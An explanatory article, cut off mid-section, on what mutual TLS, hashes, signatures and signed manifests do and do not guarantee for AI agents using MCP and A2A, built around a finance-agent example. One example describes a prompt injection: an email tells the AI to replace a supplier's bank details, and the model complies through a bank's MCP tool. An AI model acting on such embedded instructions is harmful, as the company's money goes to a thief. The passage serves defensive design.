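# Cryptographic trust between AI agents and tools: what mutual TLS, signed manifests and signed model files do and do not guarantee

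## What an encrypted channel, a signature and a hash can prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which may look up a price, search a mailbox or pay a bill. The people who run an agent rarely write all of it themselves. The tools, plugins and often the model come from other companies or from strangers. Cryptography helps them check what they receive. An encrypted channel protects traffic between two machines, a digital signature links a file to whoever holds a certain key, and a hash shows whether a file's bytes have changed. Software distributors used all of these long before agents existed.

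Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls MCP the de facto standard for communication among AI services and warns that it has spread faster than its security model has developed.

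### The parts of an agent, and who relies on whom

For example, a company's accounts department might use a finance agent that calls an invoice tool, which a packaging supplier runs on its own servers. The agent loads a plugin that writes payments into the company's ledger, and it uses a language model that the company downloaded and runs on its own machine.

- The user is an accounts clerk, who types requests and approves payments.
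- The AI application is the program that holds the rest together. MCP's word for it is the host. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a part of the specification, the host controls which connections to allow, enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation to itself.
- The model takes in text and produces text, some of which is a request to call a tool. It never connects to a data source directly, as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, point out; the application always stands in between.
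- An MCP client is a component inside the application. Each client talks to exactly one server.
- An MCP server offers tools. It can be remote, like the supplier's invoice server, or local, meaning a program on the same machine as the application.
- A plugin is code that the application loads to gain a function, here the ledger plugin.
- A package registry is a site from which people install code by name, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The ledger plugin came from one.
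- A model hub does the same job for model files. Hugging Face is the best known.

The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4471. Before this, the client has sent the supplier's server a request named `tools/list`, and the server has answered with its tool definitions: for each tool a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it expects. The application puts the definition of `get_invoice` into the model's context. The model selects that tool, and the client sends the server a message like this one (a real message has a few more required fields):

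```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_number": "4471" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "finance-agent", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies with text containing an amount and a bank account number. The application passes the text to the model, which then outputs a call to the ledger plugin to schedule the payment. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which defines these messages, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a well-designed application shows the clerk a confirmation box before any money moves.

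The company relies on the supplier's server for the account number, and if that number is false, the money goes to a thief. The company also relies on the tool's description, because that text influences what the model does next. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients and found that five did not statically check the descriptions that servers sent.

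The supplier also needs to know that the caller is its customer, or it would hand out invoices to anyone who asked. The message above does not prove this, because the client chose the name "finance-agent" for itself and any other program could send the same message. Servers also choose their own names. According to the specification, these names may not be unique, and clients should not use them to tell servers apart.

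The company has to trust the ledger plugin more than the remote tool. The supplier's server receives only what the client sends it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local MCP servers run with the same privileges as the client. A plugin inside the application also runs with the application's privileges, so such code can open any file that the application can open. For both the plugin and the model, the company also relies on the registry or hub to deliver the file that the publisher uploaded.

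The model cannot check the channel, signature or hash because it has no list of trusted keys and no access to the connection. The application, client or installer has to do every check. The NSA advises organisations to treat agents, plugins, models and end users as separate trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls.

### Hashes

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short, fixed-length value called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same digest, and any change to them will almost certainly give a different one. The US standards institute NIST calls a hash algorithm secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. With SHA-256, finding a file that matches a given digest by trial and error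 takes about 2^256 attempts, and finding any two files that share a digest takes about 2^128, both far more than any computer can make.

A hash depends only on the exact bytes of its input, whatever they mean. Two programs can write the same data with different spacing and get different digests, so people who sign structured data first convert it to one fixed form (canonicalization).

Anyone can compute a file's hash. Suppose the publisher of the ledger plugin puts the plugin and its hash on the same download page, and the installer fetches both, hashes the file and compares the results. This check detects a download that broke off halfway. But an intruder who controls the page can upload a hostile plugin and replace the published hash with the hash of that plugin, so the installer's check still passes.

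The hash has to reach the verifier by another route, or at an earlier time. If the company recorded the digest of a version that it had examined, it will notice a later swap. (Fixing an exact version or hash in this way is pinning.)

The MCP project runs a registry that lists MCP servers but does not host their code. For MCPB bundles, which are packaged MCP servers, the hash is stored separately from the file. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the publisher to put the bundle's SHA-256 hash in the registry entry, while the bundle itself is hosted among the releases of a GitHub or GitLab project. The registry does not validate the hash, but MCP clients do so before installation. If someone swaps the bundle on GitHub, the new file will not match the hash in the registry. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes the metadata of a published version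 as immutable, so they cannot edit the hash to match.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher can claim a name in the registry by proving control of a GitHub account. But a thief who takes over that account could presumably tamper with both places, by replacing the bundle and publishing a new version under the same name with a matching hash. This would affect clients that always take the newest version, but not those that stay on the old one.

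### Signatures

A digital signature combines a hash with a secret key. The publisher's software generates a pair of matching keys, and the publisher keeps one private and makes the other public. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. To sign a file, the software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. The publisher distributes the signature with the file. To verify it, the installer hashes the file again and checks whether the signature is valid for that digest and public key.

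RSA, one of the three methods in the standard, can show this with small numbers. Suppose the public key is n = 55 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 27. If the file's digest is 7, the signer computes 7^27 mod 55 (the remainder when 7^27 is divided by 55) and gets the signature, 28. The verifier computes 28^3 mod 55 and gets 7, which matches the digest. If someone alters the file and its digest becomes 8, the verifier still gets 7 from the signature, so the two no longer match and the check fails.

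To forge a signature, an attacker needs d, and anyone who can factor n into primes can work out d. Factoring 55 into 5 × 11 is easy, but real values of n have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such numbers with today's computers. Real RSA signatures also pad the digest before the calculation, but the principle is the same.

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterward. In practice, "the claimed signatory" means whoever had the private key at the time, and under the standard the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret. The signature also doesn't rule out changes made before signing. If an intruder slipped hostile code into the plugin before the publisher signed it, the signature covers that code too.

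A signature does protect against an intruder who swaps the plugin on the download page, because the intruder can't sign the new one with the publisher's private key. This works only if the installer already has the publisher's real public key. If the installer fetches the key from the same page, the intruder can replace that too, and the swapped plugin will pass the signature check.

### Certificates and the authorities that issue them

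So somebody has to vouch for public keys. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. The certificate also includes its expiry date and the purposes the key may be used for. An ordinary website certificate identifies the party by domain name. Before issuing one, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to place a random value on the site. For this basic kind of certificate, the authority does not investigate the applicant's business or honesty.

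The verifier needs the authority's public key to check the authority's signature, and that key may come with a certificate from a higher authority. This chain of certificates ends at a root certificate, which the verifier accepts without further proof because it is on a list stored on the verifier's disk. Operating systems and browsers come with such a list. A company can also run its own authority and configure its machines to accept only that one for certain connections.

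When the finance agent connects to the supplier's server, it uses TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. During the opening exchange, called the handshake, the server sends its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. It has to prove this because certificates are public and anyone can send a copy. The two machines then agree on keys that hide the traffic from others and expose any change to it on the way. Usually only the server sends a certificate and proves it has the key. With mutual TLS the client does so too, which would give the supplier better evidence of the client's identity than the name "finance-agent".

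All of this depends on starting with the right domain name. A thief can register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter and obtain a valid certificate for it. If the clerk copies that address from a fake email into the agent's settings, the TLS checks will pass and the agent will connect to the thief.

TLS also protects a message only while it is in transit. The NSA notes that MCP relies on transport encryption such as TLS but cannot enforce or verify it, and that MCP has no mechanism for message integrity. Once the client has received the invoice and saved it to a file, nothing in the file shows that it came from the supplier. If the supplier had signed the invoice, the company could still check the signature a year later.

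### Five questions

Claims that a component is "verified" or "secure" often conflate several questions, which the table separates. An artifact here is any file or set of files that one party distributes and another loads, such as a plugin, a package or a model.

| Question | What can answer it | In the finance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can others read or alter the traffic? | An encrypted channel | Protects the account number on its way from the supplier |
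| Who is at the other end? | A certificate, with proof that the other side holds its private key | Shows that the server belongs to the supplier's domain |
| Who signed this artifact? | A signature, checked with a public key that the verifier has good reason to accept | Links the ledger plugin to its publisher's key |
| Are these the signed bytes? | A fresh hash of the file, compared as part of the signature check | Detects a change to the plugin or the model since signing |
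| Is the thing safe to use? | Review, testing and limits on what it may do | Decides whether the plugin should be able to move money at all |

A signature cannot prove that software is safe. Signing is arithmetic on a digest, so the calculation with 7 and 27 gives the same result whether the file behind the digest records payments or steals money. The signer may be dishonest or mistaken. Safety also depends on where the software runs. A plugin with a bug does little harm on a test machine but a great deal on one that can pay suppliers.

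On the page for one small package, *mcp verify* (2026), PyPI states that it verified that the file with the listed checksum came from the named publisher. On the same page, PyPI explains that it distributes packages but does not audit them and cannot guarantee their security, although its staff and outside researchers try to find and remove malicious ones. The MCP registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as PyPI and to the marketplaces that reuse its list. A company that installs the ledger plugin because "the registry verified it" may therefore be relying on a safety check that nobody made.

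An auditor can sign a statement that the plugin is safe. The statement is useful, but its signature proves only that the auditor made it. The company must still judge whether the auditor was competent and examined the right version.

Signatures help with safety indirectly. A publisher who signs leaves evidence behind, and a company that accepts plugins from only four publishers has fewer people to worry about. But someone has to choose those four. Cryptography does not provide the trust policy, which sets out the accepted signers, what each may supply and what happens when a check fails. MCP's specification also leaves the choice of whom to trust open, probably unavoidably. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but whoever builds or runs the client decides which servers to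 trust.

### Five attackers

The value of a cryptographic check depends on what the attacker controls, so sorting attackers by what they control is more useful for judging these checks than the groupings in two published accounts. Gaire and colleagues describe malicious developers, supply-chain attackers who tamper with installers and updates, and insiders who misuse legitimate agents. Huang and colleagues assume an adversary who deploys an MCP server or compromises someone else's.

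- An attacker on the network controls something between the agent and the supplier, such as the office wifi. Without TLS this attacker can read the invoice and change the account number. With TLS, and a client that really checks the certificate, the most they can do is block the connection or observe that it took place.

- An attacker who controls a registry or hub can send out an altered plugin or model, with a fresh hash beside it, over a flawless TLS connection. A signature exposes the change if the verifier got the publisher's key from somewhere else. It does not expose an old version with a known flaw, because the publisher really did sign that one.

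- An attacker who holds a publisher's account or signing key can release new versions in the publisher's name. With the key, their signatures are valid. With only the account, they may get valid signatures anyway, if a build service signs whatever the account holder submits. Pinning an earlier version helps here, and so does withdrawing the key, once somebody has noticed the theft.

- A dishonest publisher uses their own name, key and certificate. MCP's security guidance lists a malicious payload inside the server itself among the attacks on local servers, and if the author put it there, every statement that the cryptography confirms is true. Only review of the code, or limits on what it can reach, will help.

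- An attacker able to write to the local disk may be a piece of malware or a colleague with access to the machine. They can alter the ledger plugin after the installer has checked it, and only another check at load time, when the application reads the plugin into memory, would catch that. They can leave the plugin alone and add a startup command to the client's configuration, another attack in the same guidance. They can also add a certificate of their own to the list of trusted roots. If they can overwrite the program that does the checking, no check on that machine means anything.

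## Mutual TLS between an agent and a remote tool server

With mutual TLS (mTLS), the finance agent presents a client certificate, which gives the supplier evidence of which program is connecting before the request for invoice 4471 arrives. Without a client certificate, the agent has to identify itself another way, usually with a token.

### The handshake, message by message

*RFC 9846* (2026), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol. It revises a 2018 text. When the supplier's server asks for a client certificate, the handshake runs as follows.

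1. ClientHello: the agent sends a fresh random value, a list of the cryptographic methods it supports, the name of the server it wants and its half of a key exchange.
2. ServerHello: the server chooses a method and returns its own random value and its own half of the key exchange. Both sides can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything after this point.
3. CertificateRequest: the server asks for a client certificate and can name the authorities it accepts. In ordinary TLS the server leaves this message out.
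4. Certificate and CertificateVerify: the server sends its certificate. It then uses the matching private key to sign a hash of all the messages so far.
5. Finished: the server sends a checksum of the handshake, which it computes with a key derived from the shared secret.
6. Certificate and CertificateVerify from the agent: once the agent has checked the server's messages, it sends its own certificate and its own signature over the handshake.
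7. Finished from the agent: the agent sends its own checksum, and can then send the `tools/call` message.

In a small-number version of the key exchange, both sides know 23 and 5. The agent picks a secret number, 3, and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10. The server picks 7 and sends 5^7 mod 23, which is 17. The agent then computes 17^3 mod 23, the server computes 10^7 mod 23, and both get 14. Someone watching the office wifi sees 10 and 17 but not 3, 7 or 14. Real connections use far larger numbers, mostly on elliptic curves, and nobody can recover the secrets from the values sent with today's computers. Both sides discard their secret numbers afterwards, so someone who steals the server's private key next year can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded this year.

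The key exchange alone does not show who is at the other end. An attacker on the wifi could run one exchange with the agent and another with the supplier, and pass messages between the two. The signature in step 4 prevents this. The supplier signs a hash of the handshake it took part in, and the agent checks the signature against its own handshake. With an attacker in between, the two handshakes have different random values and key halves, so the check fails, and the attacker can't make a new signature without the supplier's private key. The agent's signature in step 6 protects the supplier in the same way. The signed data also includes a fixed phrase that differs for servers and clients, so nobody can reuse a server's signature to pose as a client.

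The Finished messages confirm that both sides have the same keys and processed the same messages. If someone on the network had removed the stronger methods from the agent's list in step 1, the checksums would not match.

When the handshake ends, the agent has verified that the other side holds the private key for a certificate naming `mcp.supplier.example`, and that an authority on the agent's list issued the certificate. The supplier has verified the same things about the agent's certificate, which might name `finance-agent.company.example`. The agent receives no confirmation that the server accepted its certificate, because TLS 1.3 has no message for that.

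The server's configuration determines whether a client certificate is required. An agent that has no suitable certificate sends an empty certificate message, and the TLS standard allows the server either to end the connection or to continue. If an administrator makes client certificates optional, perhaps during a test, and forgets to change the setting back, the server will ask every caller for a certificate but still admit those that have none.

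A server can also give the agent a ticket, valid for up to seven days, that lets it resume the connection without certificates. If the supplier stops accepting the agent's certificate, it should also cancel those tickets or check the agent's status at each resumption.

### Where the agent's certificate comes from

The supplier decides which authorities it accepts for client certificates. Its list of trusted authorities is separate from a browser's and can contain just one.

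#### A private authority

The accounts company can run its own certificate authority and send the supplier its root certificate. The supplier adds the root to its list and records which names may fetch which invoices. It should accept a certificate from this authority only if the name on it belongs to the company. Otherwise the company could issue a certificate in another customer's name and read that customer's invoices. The supplier can avoid this by running the authority itself and issuing a certificate to each customer, but then every customer has to manage a separate certificate for each supplier.

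#### SPIFFE

A certificate that lasts for a year depends on its private key staying secret for a year, often in a file on a server. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that avoids the need for such long-lived keys by giving short-lived identities to running programs, which it calls workloads. The finance agent's identity might be `spiffe://company.example/finance-agent`, and its certificate would contain that address.

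SPIRE, the best-known implementation, issues the certificates through a helper process on each machine. When the finance agent requests a certificate, the helper gets details of the calling process from the operating system, such as its user account or container, and compares them with the entries an administrator has registered. If they match, the helper supplies a certificate and its private key. The agent needs no password. By default the certificate lasts one hour and SPIRE renews it before it expires, so a copied key is of little use the next day.

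The identity is only as precise as the registered entry. If the administrator registered only the user account "finance", any program running under that account can obtain the agent's certificate. Companies that connect to each other must also exchange the public keys of their SPIFFE authorities and keep them up to date.

#### Public authorities

Until recently, an ordinary website certificate listed both server and client identification as purposes, so a company could use one public certificate for its website and its agent.

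Public authorities are now ending this, mainly because of Google's Chrome browser. In February 2025, Chrome changed the policy for its list of trusted authorities and began to require separate certificate chains for servers (Ristić, 2025, *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*). Under the current version, *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (Google Chrome, 2026), Chrome uses the list only to authenticate servers. The policy doesn't apply to private authorities, or to client certificates as such, but an authority has to comply if it wants Chrome users to reach its customers' websites.

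Two large authorities have published their schedules. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), which the organisation updated in March 2026, sets out a removal in stages. DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* describes a slower one. (EKU, or extended key usage, is the technical name for the list of purposes.)

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
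| 1 October 2025 | DigiCert leaves out the client purpose unless the customer asks for it |
| 13 May 2026 | Let's Encrypt limits it to accounts that have already requested such certificates |
| 15 June 2026 | Chrome requires newly disclosed intermediate authorities to serve only server authentication |
| 8 July 2026 | Let's Encrypt's last day for issuing certificates with the client purpose |
| 1 March 2027 | DigiCert stops issuing them even on request |
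| 15 March 2027 | Chrome requires every new website certificate to list only the server purpose |

Public certificate authorities therefore stop issuing client certificates on different dates. On these schedules, a company could get a new client certificate from DigiCert in October 2026, but not from Let's Encrypt. DigiCert says certificates it issues before March 2027 will remain trusted until they expire.

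For two connected companies, the trouble is likely to come when the agent's software automatically renews its certificate. The new certificate lists only the server purpose, so the supplier's server rejects it. The cause may take some time to find because nobody changed a setting on either side.

Let's Encrypt recommends a private certificate authority for many of these uses. For connections between several organisations, DigiCert offers certificates under the X9 PKI, which has its own common root, is independent of the browsers, and allows both client and server authentication. DigiCert also has older roots that still allow client authentication, but Chrome and Firefox do not trust certificates from them.

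The change creates work for companies but probably does little to weaken security. A supplier that accepted any certificate from a public authority, without checking the domain name in it, would have admitted almost anyone.

### What MCP requires of a connection

MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages, called transports. A remote server uses Streamable HTTP, in which the client sends each message as an HTTP POST request to a single address. The other transport, discussed below, is for programs on the same machine.

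Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional in the protocol's 28 July 2026 version. For implementations that support it over HTTP, the specification builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. The accounts clerk logs in at an authorization server and agrees to the access. The authorization server then gives the MCP client an access token, which the client includes in every HTTP request to the supplier's MCP server. This is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it.

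The specification places several limits on these tokens:

- The client must say which MCP server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it.
- The client must not put the token in a web address, where logs and browser histories would record it.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If it needs to call one, it has to get a separate token.

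Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization server endpoints to use HTTPS, which is HTTP over TLS. For other communication, it refers to the general rules of OAuth 2.1.

These rules don't require mutual TLS. The specification bases its authorization rules on ten listed standards and drafts, and the standard for tying tokens to client certificates isn't one of them. A supplier may still ask for a client certificate as an extra check, but it can't assume that every MCP client has one.

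The July version also removed sessions and the header that identified them from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that used to recognise a client by its session now has to check each request using the information sent with it, especially the token.

#### The NSA's advice

The NSA's MCP guidance, published in May 2026, is based on the previous version of the specification, from November 2025. The NSA found that many implementations have no authentication. It also criticised MCP for relying on bearer tokens without rules for renewing, revoking and reusing them, which could let an attacker replay messages or take over a valid session.

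The July version addresses part of this criticism. It recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens, and requires them to replace refresh tokens (which a client exchanges for new access tokens) for clients that can't store a secret securely. But neither measure stops a thief from using a stolen access token before it expires.

The NSA recommends signing MCP messages themselves, with an expiry time and data that lets the receiver detect repeats, but it does not discuss mutual TLS. It also advises organisations to scan their networks for MCP servers that anyone can reach without logging in.

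#### OpenAI's client certificates

At least one AI developer already uses client certificates for MCP. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, a page of its developer documentation, ChatGPT presents a certificate that OpenAI manages whenever it connects to an MCP server. A server that wants to check it should confirm that:

- the certificate chains to OpenAI's intermediate authority for these connections
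- it is valid for client authentication
- it contains the name `mtls.prod.connectors.openai.com`.

OpenAI advises against pinning the certificate's fingerprint, because it may replace the certificate while keeping the same authority.

### Example – one certificate for many customers

The supplier opens its invoice server to ChatGPT and checks OpenAI's certificate. The check passes when a clerk at the accounts company uses ChatGPT to fetch an invoice. It also passes when a stranger with a ChatGPT account connects to the same server, because ChatGPT presents OpenAI's certificate both times.

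The certificate shows that the request came from ChatGPT, but not which of its customers made it. OpenAI therefore tells developers to use mutual TLS to authenticate ChatGPT and OAuth to authenticate the user. The accounts company can't fix this by supplying its own certificate, because ChatGPT doesn't support certificates from customers.

OpenAI has a similar rule for traffic in the other direction. Customers can require client certificates for requests to OpenAI's API, but OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that these requests still need the usual key or token.

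### Tokens tied to a certificate

Suppose the supplier's server logs complete requests while engineers look for a fault. A contractor who can read the log copies the finance agent's access token and uses it to request invoices from a laptop at home. The token is genuine, valid for another hour and meant for this server, so the server returns the invoices. Model Context Protocol describes this risk and says that such requests appear legitimate to the server.

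RFC 8705, an IETF standard from 2020, makes the stolen token useless to the contractor. When the agent requests a token, it connects to the authorization server with mutual TLS. The authorization server computes the SHA-256 hash of the agent's certificate and puts it in the token. The contents of the token might then look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.supplier.example",
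  "aud": "https://mcp.supplier.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "bwcK0esc..." }
}
```

The `iss` field names the authorization server, `aud` names the server that may accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time. The `cnf` field (for "confirmation") holds the hash. The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can change the hash without making the signature invalid.

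When a request arrives, the supplier's server hashes the certificate from the current TLS connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If the contractor connects with their own certificate, the hashes differ and the server rejects the token. A copy of the agent's certificate would have the right hash, but the contractor can't complete the handshake with it because they don't have the private key for step 6.

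Mutual TLS does not protect against malware on the agent's own machine. Malware that can read the agent's token and private key can copy both. A security chip that never releases the key prevents malware from copying it, but the malware can still make requests from that machine for as long as it runs there.

The hash covers the whole certificate, so a token stops working as soon as the agent switches to a new one. If its SPIFFE certificates are renewed hourly, the agent needs new tokens at least that often. The client, the authorization server and the MCP server all have to support the scheme. Since the MCP specification does not require it, a company has to arrange support with each supplier.

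### A proxy that ends the TLS connection

Many organisations put a load balancer or another proxy in front of their servers. The July version of MCP makes this easier because a simple load balancer can now route requests by the `Mcp-Method` header, as Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) explains. The load balancer has to decrypt a request to read this header, so the agent's TLS connection ends there. The load balancer carries out the handshake and checks the agent's certificate, and the MCP server behind it receives neither the certificate nor the handshake signature.

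The proxy usually uses another header to pass on what it learned from the client certificate. RFC 9440, an IETF document from 2023, defines a header named `Client-Cert` for the certificate itself, and some products use their own headers. The MCP server reads the header and treats the request as coming from the finance agent.

Such a header is ordinary text that any program can write, and certificates are public. The arrangement fails in two common ways:

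- The MCP server accepts connections from elsewhere. An attacker inside the supplier's network connects to it directly and adds a `Client-Cert` header with a copy of the agent's certificate. No one ever checks whether the attacker has the private key.
- The proxy does not remove headers that arrive from outside. An attacker connects without a certificate and includes the header in the request, and the proxy forwards it unchanged.

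To prevent this, the proxy should delete every incoming copy of the header before adding its own, and the MCP server should accept connections only from the proxy. Mutual TLS between the two is a good way to enforce the second rule. Certificate-bound tokens need the same precautions, because the MCP server now has to check them against the certificate in the header.

Proxies on the company's side can also interfere with mutual TLS. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections, so that MCP components can reach only approved addresses. If the proxy checks only the destination, mutual TLS works as before. But some proxies decrypt traffic to inspect it, which requires their own handshake with the supplier, and they can't complete it without the agent's private key. The company must either exempt the supplier from inspection or give the proxy a certificate, in which case the supplier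 authenticates the proxy.

A tunnel also changes which program connects directly to the tool server. With OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, a company can keep its MCP server off the public internet. A program inside the company's network regularly checks OpenAI for waiting requests, forwards them to the MCP server and returns the answers. Because the server's direct connection is with this program, it presumably can't check ChatGPT's certificate itself.

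### Signing the request instead of the connection

If the agent signs the request itself, the signature can travel through the proxy with it. RFC 9421, an IETF standard from 2024, defines a way to do this for HTTP. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign, and its software writes them out in a fixed form. For the invoice request, the text to be signed might be:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": mcp.supplier.example
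"@path": /mcp
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest");created=1791381600;expires=1791381660;
  nonce="k7Qx2m";keyid="finance-agent-1"
```

(The last entry is a single line in a real request.) The agent signs this text with its private key and sends the signature in a header. A second header lists the signed parts and the settings, so the supplier's server can rebuild the same text from the request it received. The server looks up the public key for `finance-agent-1` and checks the signature.

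The server also has to hash the body and compare the result with the `content-digest` line, because the signature covers only that line. If the server skips this step, an attacker who controls the proxy can change the invoice number in the body and leave the old hash in the header, and the signature will still be valid.

The server also needs a rule for which parts of a request a signature must cover. A valid signature over the method alone wouldn't protect the body or the destination. If the agent signs the header that contains the access token, a thief can't reuse that signature with a different token. But to make a stolen token useless, the server must also accept that token only with signatures from the agent's key.

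In the example, the request expires after 60 seconds. The `nonce` is a value that the agent uses only once. If the server stores recent nonces, it can reject a copy of the request that arrives within that minute.

| | Mutual TLS | HTTP message signature |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hide the traffic? | Yes | No, so the request still needs TLS |
| What does it protect from changes? | Everything sent over the connection | The parts that the signer listed |
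| Can a server behind a proxy check it? | No, it has to trust the proxy | Yes, if the proxy leaves the signed parts unchanged |
| Does it stop repeated requests? | Someone on the network can't replay recorded traffic | Only if the server checks the expiry time and remembers nonces |
| Can someone check it a year later? | No | Yes, with a stored copy of the message and the public key |

RFC 9421 lets the two companies decide how the supplier obtains the agent's public key. An attacker who can add a key under the name `finance-agent-1` can sign as the agent. Certificates at least come with an established system for tying public keys to names.

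The NSA's approach differs slightly in putting signatures inside the JSON text of the MCP message. These would also work without HTTP, but the signer and verifier must first agree on one fixed form of the JSON (canonicalization). RFC 9421 avoids this step for the body because the hash covers the exact bytes. The MCP authorization rules don't require either kind of signature.

### The program, the user and the model's intention

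The finance agent's client certificate identifies a workload, not the person using it. If two clerks use the agent and one is allowed to see invoices only up to €10,000, the supplier still receives the same certificate for both. The supplier can distinguish the clerks if each has their own access token, provided that the agent keeps the tokens separate and sends the right one.

The certificate also doesn't distinguish between the parts of a program. A hostile ledger plugin running inside the application may be able to read the private key or send requests over the connection the application has already opened. The supplier can't tell these requests from those the clerk asked for.

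The certificate also doesn't describe what the agent is meant to do. Signed agent cards, part of a protocol for communication between agents, can describe an agent's skills, but they too are written in advance and don't show why the agent made a particular request.

### Example – a valid certificate and a misled agent

A thief sends the company an email that looks like a payment reminder. It contains an instruction for the AI to replace the supplier's bank details before paying. The clerk asks the agent to deal with the day's reminders. The model reads the email, follows the instruction and calls a tool on the bank's MCP server to change the account number.

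An agent can pass every check when it connects to a bank over mutual TLS and still change a payee so that the next payment goes to a thief. Its certificate is valid, its private key is in the right place, and its token permits changes to payees.

The bank correctly identified the finance agent, but the agent had been misled before it opened the connection, and the handshake does not check what the model has read. A trusted server can also send misleading text, in its answers or its tool descriptions. The NSA warns that other agents may mistake the output of MCP tools for instructions, and it advises treating every output as untrusted, even from a vetted component.

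The company needs other controls for this case, such as giving the agent a token without permission to change bank details, or requiring a clerk to confirm each change by calling the supplier on a known number. A confirmation box in the application helps only if it shows the old and new account numbers and the clerk compares them.

Mutual TLS can still help in investigating such an incident. If the bank logs the certificate with each request, investigators can establish that the change came through the finance agent and not from an outsider with a stolen token.

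### Local servers without a network connection

The handshake has no role when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server runs on the same machine as the client. In MCP's stdio transport, the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. There is no network traffic to encrypt and no remote party to identify. The only assurance of the server's identity is that the client started the program itself.

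Security therefore depends on which program the client started, so the client has to check the file's signature or hash before running it.

Under the Model Context Protocol, implementations that use stdio should take credentials from the environment instead of following the protocol's OAuth rules. These credentials are often passed as environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. A local server might get the password for a company's accounting system this way. Other programs running under the same user account can often read these variables, so the password is no safer than that account.

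Some local servers use HTTP even though the client is on the same machine. These servers have a network address, so a web page open in the clerk's browser may be able to send them requests. DNS rebinding, for example, makes the attacker's domain name point to the clerk's computer, so that the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's website. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the site a request comes from, and to refuse invalid values. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine. This blocks other computers on the office network but not other programs on the clerk's computer.

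## Signed agent cards in the A2A protocol

The finance agent may also have to deal with other agents, such as a supplier's agent that settles invoice disputes. The two may exchange messages for days before they agree on a refund. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for such exchanges. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and version 1.0, the first stable one, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The project passed 150 organisations in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

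MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects it to agents that other companies run. An A2A client sends a task and receives the result, but it can't see which tools or data the other agent used.

### The agent card

Before the finance agent can send a task, it needs the other agent's card, a JSON file with that agent's name, skills, endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and accepted authentication methods. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every A2A server to provide one. Clients usually find the card on the server's domain at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, but they can also get it from a registry or their own configuration.

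A small card for the supplier's agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Agent",
  "description": "Settles invoice disputes",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agent.supplier.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
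  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "dispute",
      "name": "Dispute an invoice",
      "description": "Checks a disputed amount",
      "tags": ["invoices"]
    }
  ]
}
```

These are the eight required fields. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists six more optional fields, including `signatures` and `securitySchemes`, which specifies the accepted authentication methods.

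The client sends its tasks to the first endpoint in the card's list that the client supports. Anyone who can alter the card on its way to the client can therefore redirect the tasks to another server. They can also remove an authentication requirement or list skills the agent doesn't have, as the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, notes in *Card Signing*.

### How a publisher signs a card

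The signing procedure in A2A 1.0 has seven steps:

1. Leave out the `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself.
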